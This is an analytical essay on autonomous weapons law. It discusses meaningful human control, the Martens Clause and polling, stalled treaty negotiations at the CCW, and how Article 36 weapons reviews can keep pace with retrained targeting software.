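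States have since tried to be more specific. According to a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General, summarized by Zamani, humans should keep enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, exercise judgment "to the extent required by" IHL, and be able to limit the weapon's targets and tasks. They should also be able to limit the duration, area and scale of its use, change its mission, and interrupt or deactivate it. The commander of the radar-hunting munition can set every limit before launch. Once jamming cuts the radio link, however, she can no longer change its mission or stop it, so the munition fails the last two requirements no matter how narrow those limits are. The requirement about judgment is close to circular, because the ICRC and Sari disagree about how much human judgment IHL requires.

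The United States objects that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, and that computers might do some things better than people. Cox goes further, using the example of an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. He argues that the engineers who decided what counts as a threat made the real targeting decision, and that the machine only carries it out. This is plausible for a shell in flight, which is a threat whatever surrounds it, but an engineer cannot decide in advance whether a particular man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer.

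Zamani would keep meaningful human control as a framework for design and legal review, not as a battlefield test. His proposal is workable, but it gives up most of what campaigners want. States that oppose a treaty can say they already practise meaningful human control if it means careful rules and reviews, but requiring a person to approve each target would rule out every AWS by definition. The phrase has probably succeeded in diplomacy in large part because it doesn't specify which meaning is intended.

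### The Martens Clause and public opinion

Mako also argues for human control on grounds that do not depend on accountability. He holds that the Martens Clause can make a weapon unlawful if it lacks human control and violates humane standards. Human Rights Watch made the clause central to *Heed the Call* (2018), its case for a ban.

Because the clause only fills gaps in treaty law, defenders of existing law can answer that IHL already covers AWS. Supporters of a ban therefore have to name something the targeting rules leave out. Their best example is probably the radar's crew, who are lawful targets but whom a machine selects and kills.

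They also have to establish what "the dictates of public conscience" are. Campaigners often cite opinion polls. A 2017 post on the ICRC's blog reported that most of these polls found respondents deeply disturbed by the prospect of autonomous weapons, but it also warned of obvious problems with the method.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons was. He reused a question from an earlier survey by Charli Carpenter, but asked some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Opposition fell somewhat, and Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that AWS violate the public conscience. Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that opposition unsurprisingly fell because he had primed respondents. Horowitz answered on the same site,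 in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that nearly every question frames the issue somehow, and that hers could not separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons.

A later survey experiment, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), starts from the problem that earlier experiments focused almost entirely on Americans and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have raised approval. In 2026 the blog published *Using (and Abusing) Polling*, a post based on a journal article about the place of public attitudes in the debate over military AI.

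Better surveys would not settle the matter. Opposition that shrinks because a weapon protects one's own soldiers may never have been a moral conviction, or it may be one that people drop when it becomes hard to keep. The law of war exists largely to hold people to their standards in that situation. Polls can help a government decide whether to support a treaty, but they are much weaker evidence that the clause already prohibits these weapons.

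### Whether states will agree on a treaty

Mako concludes that a new treaty on military AI is legally necessary but unlikely in practice, a view also expressed in the title of another 2026 post on the blog, *The De Jure Necessity and De Facto Improbability of Establishing a New Military AI Treaty*. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), he uses China to explain why a treaty is unlikely. China supports a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" and says weapons must stay under human control. But a 2022 Chinese working paper would prohibit only a weapon that meets five criteria at once. The weapon must be lethal, operate fully autonomously with no possibility of intervention, be impossible to terminate, have indiscriminate effects, and evolve beyond human control.

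Mako calls this a remarkably narrow line. The proposal would not prohibit the radar-hunting munition, because its six-hour limit ends the mission. It would prohibit almost nothing new, since every weapon that meets all five criteria is indiscriminate and existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

Cox attributes the lack of agreement to definitions. The rocket-defence gun can count as semi-autonomous, human-supervised or autonomous depending on its mode, so a treaty that sorts weapons by human involvement alone would put the same gun in several categories. He would also sort weapons by their purpose, what autonomy contributes to their functions and the type of programming. But he acknowledges that staying in the CCW serves US strategic interests, and clearer definitions would not change those interests.

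In *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026), Mei Ching Liu, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, explained how the consensus rule serves opponents of a binding instrument, among whom she listed Israel, Russia and the United States. If the GGE failed, supporters could call the group deadlocked and start negotiations elsewhere. If it agreed on a text, they would find it hard to persuade others to abandon ten years of work. Opponents therefore had a reason to help the group succeed, and could then extend its talks without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

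The GGE finished on 5 September, and a United Nations (2026) transcript records that it adopted its final report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as significantly watered down, but noted record support for negotiating binding rules. *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, a post in the blog's index, argued for judging the report more favourably. Mako considers the delay harmful because each year without rules brings the weapons closer to routine use.

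The CCW Review Conference in November agreed to more talks. CNA reported on 21 November that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the agreement, which left open whether future measures would be legally binding (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Foulkes described the result as a failure to deliver binding rules (*Killer robots*, 2026).

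How many states wanted such rules depends on what one counts.

| Number of states | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 | A binding instrument, in late 2021 | Cox |
| 39 | A joint statement in September 2025 urging immediate negotiations on the basis of the rolling text | Mako on China |
| More than 70 | Negotiations on the basis of the GGE's draft elements, as of August 2026 | Liu |
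| More than 120 | A new treaty on AWS, as of March 2026 | Mako on accountability |
| 156 | A UN resolution of November 2025 calling for the GGE to complete its elements | Mako on China |

Liu's figure is the most relevant to the November decision. The 156 votes are the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, since a state can want the GGE to finish its work without wanting a binding result. China abstained on that resolution, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

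Supporters of new rules can still negotiate outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines that way in 14 months, and they negotiated the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons through the UN General Assembly. In both cases, two-thirds majorities decided matters of substance. Cox warned in his post that an outside process on autonomous weapons might produce a treaty without international consensus. No single state could block such a treaty, but it would bind only the states that chose to join.

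## Whether legal review can keep up with weapons that change

A treaty on autonomous weapons is some way off, so for now the main legal check on a new weapon of this kind is a review by lawyers for the state that wants to field it. Their opinion covers only one version of the weapon. That was adequate for an artillery shell, which doesn't change after it is made, but soldiers may soon be able to retrain an autonomous weapon's software overnight.

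### How the United States reviews a weapon

The Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974. Its directives cover every new or modified weapon, and Army Regulation 27-53 sets the Army's procedure. Michael Meier, then the Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war, described that procedure in *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, a post for the blog's 2022 symposium. Lawyers should first review a weapon before full-scale development, and they must finish a final review before the Army awards the initial production contract. The National Security Law Division, which works for the Army's top lawyer, does most of these reviews.

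The reviewers answer three questions from the Defense Department's Law of War Manual. Does a specific legal rule prohibit the weapon, as one prohibits blinding lasers? Would its intended use cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose? Is it inherently indiscriminate? If the weapon passes, they can still recommend restrictions, extra training or special rules of engagement. In *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (2025), Davit Khachatryan, a researcher in international law, mentions a loitering munition that was reportedly approved for use only on open battlefields until its sensors could tell rifles from medical stretchers.

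For an AWS, such restrictions probably matter more than the three questions. Trumbull's hypothetical drone, despite its mistakes with school buses, would probably not count as inherently indiscriminate, because a commander could use it lawfully in an empty desert. Natalia Jevglevskaja of the University of New South Wales explains in *Same but Different* (2024) that reviewers have traditionally examined a weapon's characteristics and presumed that whoever fired it would obey the targeting rules. But the operator of an AWS may not know when or where it will strike, so reviewers have to consider those rules themselves.

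Jevglevskaja gives the example of a system that is designed to attack hostile ships but, in testing, mistakes friendly fishing boats for them. Reviewers might ask for an additional friend-or-foe identification system, or for human intervention before every attack. But if a human had to approve every attack, the system would no longer be an AWS.

A separate Pentagon directive on autonomy, 3000.09, requires testers to show that a weapon functions as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that the 2023 revision calls for "sufficient confidence" that it will, where the older text said that testing would "ensure" it. The new wording is softer but more realistic, since testers cannot anticipate everything an enemy will try.

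Some targeting software gets no legal review. In a 2020 exercise, the Army used three programs, TITAN, Prometheus and FIRESTORM, to go from collecting sensor data to choosing a weapon in 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes. None of them selects or engages a target on its own, so Meier concluded that none would require a weapons review. Jevglevskaja thinks it may be "cavalier" to skip software that detects and ranks targets, even when an operator makes the final decision. The reports about Lavender support her view, because a hurried operator relies heavily on the software's accuracy.

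### Whether every state has to do this

Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. The United States told SIPRI that its policy does not require lawyers to review new methods as such. If Article 36 bound every state, the United States would find it harder to exclude a program like Prometheus from review.

Not everyone shares McKee and Colclough's view that the article is generally not customary law. The ICRC wrote in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, which Meier quotes, that the duty "arguably" applies to all states, whether or not they have joined the Protocol. Khachatryan reports that some lawyers treat the article as customary law but takes no position.

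A customary rule needs widespread practice by states that believe the law requires it, and there is little evidence of that. Of the Protocol's 174 parties, Jevglevskaja counted about 20 that were known to have a review mechanism. The United States, Israel and Türkiye conduct reviews without being parties, but the US government describes its reviews as policy. It is difficult to argue that all other states have accepted the duty through their conduct when most parties do not appear to perform it.

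McKee and Colclough draw the better argument from states' other commitments. A state that has promised not to use unlawful weapons cannot reliably keep that promise without checking what it buys. But this implied duty is too vague to settle who must do the checking, or whether a software update counts as a new weapon.

States endorse legal reviews more readily than they conduct them. Jevglevskaja writes that experts scarcely mentioned the duty when they first met in Geneva in 2014, but the GGE's consensus reports have acknowledged it repeatedly since 2018. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a US working paper for the group, gave views on how to review weapons with autonomous functions and called the existing law a "robust and appropriate framework". Sanders and Cavdarski (2024), in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*, note that legal reviews have attracted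 much attention in the debate over regulating AWS. Yet fewer than half of NATO's members conduct formal Article 36 reviews, according to Khachatryan, although all but two have ratified the Protocol.

### Tires on tanks

At the May 2025 symposium, participants considered an enemy who puts tires on its tanks. The tires change how the tanks look to an autonomous weapon's sensors, so the weapon stops recognising them as military objectives. Engineers can retrain the software on the new appearance, but the enemy will then try something else. In their post of 12 November 2025, McKee and Colclough ask how an army can keep up when it may need to change its software within hours.

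Under current Army policy, if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion becomes invalid and the National Security Law Division must review the weapon again. Retraining doesn't change the intended use here, since the weapon still targets tanks, but whether it substantially changes the anticipated effects is less clear. McKee and Colclough do not say whether this update would require a new review, and they want the Army to define the threshold more strictly.

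The enemy's trick creates little legal difficulty by itself, because a weapon that fails to recognize tanks does not endanger civilians. Retraining the weapon to counter the trick may endanger civilians, because software that has learned to treat tires as part of a tank may also mistake a farm trailer stacked with tires for one. Suppose the original version mistook one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a tank, and the retrained version mistakes one in 100. If the errors are independent and the weapon scans 200 lorries, the chance of at least one mistaken match rises from 18 percent to 87 percent. The weapon's purpose and warhead are the same, but its anticipated effects have changed substantially.

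Nobody can see this by reading a description of the update. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no worse than one in 1,000, testers would have to show the software about 3,000 lorries and find no mistakes. A computer can process that many stored images quickly, but the images have to resemble what the weapon will encounter, and perhaps nobody has yet photographed many lorries carrying tires in that region.

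One of three reforms McKee and Colclough propose would let legal advisers in the field make the first review, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matures. During named combat operations, lower levels could also be given more power to approve weapons. A brigade's lawyer could start within the hour and would know which civilian vehicles use the local roads. But Jevglevskaja warns that an adviser in the field may lack the manufacturer's data and access to people who understand the algorithms. The adviser also works beside a commander who wants the weapon back by nightfall. If soldiers can use it after only a preliminary opinion, the final review may come after the attacks it was meant to prevent.

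They would also let theatre commanders and their legal staff carry out some kinds of review. Headquarters would approve the base system, and theatre staff would check later modifications. This could remove most updates from the queue in Washington, and a theatre staff can probably get more technical help than a brigade can. The risk is that ten small updates may each look minor compared with the one before, yet together produce a weapon that the original reviewers would not recognise. Jevglevskaja would allow a local adviser to approve updates only if the weapon's behaviour stays within the scope of the preceding review. It would be safer to compare every version with the one headquarters approved, and to have headquarters specify in advance which tests a retrained version must pass.

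Their last proposal is a streamlined board within the National Security Law Division that sets priorities and fast-tracks urgent cases, with AI-assisted screening to sort them. Of the three proposals, this keeps the most expertise and probably sacrifices the least rigour, but it also gains the least speed. McKee and Colclough complain that centralised review is a "single point of failure", and this proposal keeps review centralised. If the screening software wrongly sorts a retraining update as routine, the specialists may never look at it.

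All of these changes speed up the legal work, but not necessarily the testing. *The Weapon Passed Legal Review, Then the Software Changed*, a 2026 post, notes that every legal opinion rests on a statement of facts. Under the Army's regulation, the program office requesting a review must describe the system, its intended use and its anticipated effects. After an overnight retraining, that description no longer fits the weapon, and a new one may have to come from the soldiers who made the change. McKee and Colclough are right that the present procedure is too slow for a war like Ukraine's. Their reforms seem workable for narrow updates with agreed tests, but quick approval of anything broader may show little about whether the weapon is lawful.

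### An aircraft that one update can turn into another weapon

Khachatryan places more weight on repeated review. His example is the Fury, an uncrewed jet that the American company Anduril builds for the US Air Force to fly alongside piloted fighters. It can carry the AIM-120, a missile that American lawyers reviewed long ago, but the software that classifies threats and chooses among them is new. In his view, each major software build or change of payload reopens the question of whether the weapon is lawful.

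His own description of the aircraft shows why. He writes in one place that the Fury can attack targets unless a human supervisor intervenes, and in another that a human must authorise each engagement. Under the working definition, the Fury is an AWS if the human has only a veto, but not if the human must approve each attack. In *Compliance by Design I*, Mako describes an aircraft whose software only proposes actions and cannot authorise lethal force. Khachatryan worries that a single update could move the aircraft from one arrangement to the other. A reviewer who had examined only the airframe and the missile would have missed the most important feature, which is whether a human must authorise each attack.

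Exports complicate review further. A Fury that has passed American review becomes a "new" weapon again when Poland or Norway buys it, because Article 36 requires each party to reach its own judgment. But Anduril treats its trained models as trade secrets, and US export rules keep critical software in encrypted modules. Khachatryan argues that allied lawyers cannot be satisfied that the software can comply with the principle of distinction if they cannot examine how it distinguishes a threat from a false signal. A single update might wait for weeks in a European export office while the lawyers trace its training data. He suggests attaching the necessary technical disclosures to export licences, or forming a joint NATO review cell.

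Access to code would help, but less than he implies. A lawyer can learn very little from a large neural network's parameters about whether it will confuse two kinds of vehicle, and would learn more from test results on relevant examples. An ally that could run its own tests on each version might need to see less of Anduril's code.

Khachatryan and the two Army lawyers disagree less than they first appear to, since he also wants allies to streamline what triggers a review and they also accept that a substantial change needs one. They also have different weapons in mind. An aircraft due to be fully operational in 2030 has a manufacturer, a test programme and time for legal review. Soldiers adapting cheap drones at the front have much less manufacturer support, testing and time, so a rule that suits one case could be reckless or unworkable in the other. *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), another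 post on the Pentagon's reviews, opens by contrasting American drones that cost millions of dollars each with Ukraine's rapid battlefield innovation.

### Building the law into the weapon

Mako wants to settle more of this before a weapon reaches soldiers. His Compliance by Design standard includes a legal review before the weapon enters service, technical safeguards such as geofences and abort mechanisms, and records that let reviewers see how legal concerns affected the design.

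Retraining would affect some of these safeguards more than others. A geofence, which confines a weapon to a set area, can still work whatever the recognition software has learned. A confidence threshold may become less reliable, because a score of 95 percent from a retrained model may correspond to a different error rate. Shield AI's Hivemind, one of the programs that can fly the Fury, has separate monitors that keep the main software within preset limits. Reviewers could approve updates faster if they knew that such limits would hold, but a monitor that keeps an aircraft within a set area cannot detect whether the software has mistaken another vehicle for a tank.

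Mako's finding on American platforms comes from a February 2026 test in which a Fury switched in flight from Hivemind to Anduril's Lattice software and completed the same mission points under both. He considers the data useful to legal reviewers because it helps show that the system is predictable. It does help show that the aircraft flies and carries out tasks predictably, but it is no evidence that either program can tell soldiers from civilians. The test also showed that the software in control during a flight may not be the software a lawyer reviewed before take-off.

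*Compliance by Design II* (2026) examines American software. The Air Force now owns a common architecture that lets programs from different companies run on different aircraft. In April 2026 a Northrop Grumman test aircraft passed control among three companies' programs during a three-hour flight. Mako finds that the architecture's standard interfaces and records lower some of the barriers that proprietary systems create for reviewers, but he concedes that many algorithms remain proprietary and that frequent updates make it hard to keep the records current. Interchangeable software also gives reviewers more combinations to check.

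*Compliance by Design III* (2026) reports little public evidence that Chinese manufacturers built in automated target discrimination, abort functions or auditable checks on proportionality at the design stage. In March 2026 a Chinese state company demonstrated Atlas, a system in which one operator directed up to 96 drones. The company said the drones could distinguish targets autonomously. China has been a party to Additional Protocol I since 1983, so Article 36 binds it, but outsiders know little about how it reviews weapons.

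Mako's clearest example of lawyers taking part early comes from Europe. According to *Compliance by Design IV* (2026), the Future Combat Air System, a project for a crewed fighter and accompanying drones, required legal sign-off before engineers fixed major choices such as how much autonomy to allow. The fighter project has since failed, so it is an example of good procedure but not of a lawful weapon. Mako also doubts that the same heavy requirements can work for an expendable drone that costs €499 before tax. He is probably right, and soldiers will modify cheap drones most often.

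In *Compliance by Design V* (2026), Mako finds that Israeli manufacturers rely mainly on the operator. With Elbit's SkyStriker, for example, a person designates the target and can abort the attack. The design offers few independent safeguards if jamming cuts the link or an operator has too much to supervise. Mako generalises too far when he writes that the decision to use lethal force in these systems remains entirely human. He himself mentions that weapons in the Harpy family have a more autonomous mode against radars, and Sari treats the original Harpy as a weapon that makes the final identification itself.

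Mako concludes that compliance is a spectrum. American firms have the most mature publicly documented practice, Europe has written similar principles into funding and procurement but remains fragmented, China is difficult to assess, and Israel relies on human judgment at the point of attack. In March Mako wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but by September he was writing that autonomous weapons are neither inherently lawful nor unlawful, and that their compliance will depend mostly on engineering choices.

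The word "publicly" matters because he works from published documents. He left Russia out of the industry posts because too little information was available. A Chinese or Israeli weapon may have safeguards that appear in a classified specification but not in its brochure, and a safeguard that an American company advertises may work poorly in combat. His spectrum therefore partly measures how much companies and governments disclose, and it is better evidence of which weapons outsiders can check than of which weapons comply.

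His standard also requires "auditable proportionality metrics", which he faults Israeli designs for lacking. There may be nobody who knows how to build these, because engineers have no common unit for civilian harm and military gain.

### What a review leaves undone

Each state reviews its own weapons, and two careful reviewers can reach different conclusions about the same weapon. The state also chooses the lawyers who assess a weapon it may badly want. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) reported that the ICRC welcomed national reviews but did not think states could leave the fundamental questions about the human role in the use of force "solely" to those reviews. On that view, states first need to agree on limits to autonomy, because reviewers can only apply existing rules.

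Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their findings, and most reviews stay secret. States have good military reasons for this, since an enemy who knew which images confuse a weapon's sensors would use them. But because of the secrecy, governments cannot tell whether another state's review was rigorous or a formality, or learn from one another's mistakes. Outsiders like Mako have to infer the quality of reviews from press releases and flight demonstrations.

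A review also takes place before any particular attack. Lawyers may establish that the retrained software recognises a tank with tires on it, but they cannot know in advance whether a tank it finds will be beside a clinic. The duty to verify the target and weigh the harm of attacking it still applies when the weapon is used. Russell Buchan therefore argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) that reviews should help inform commanders how to use such technology lawfully. Reviewers of the retrained software would need to tell the commander how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank, and she would have to decide whether to launch the weapon over a road that civilians use.
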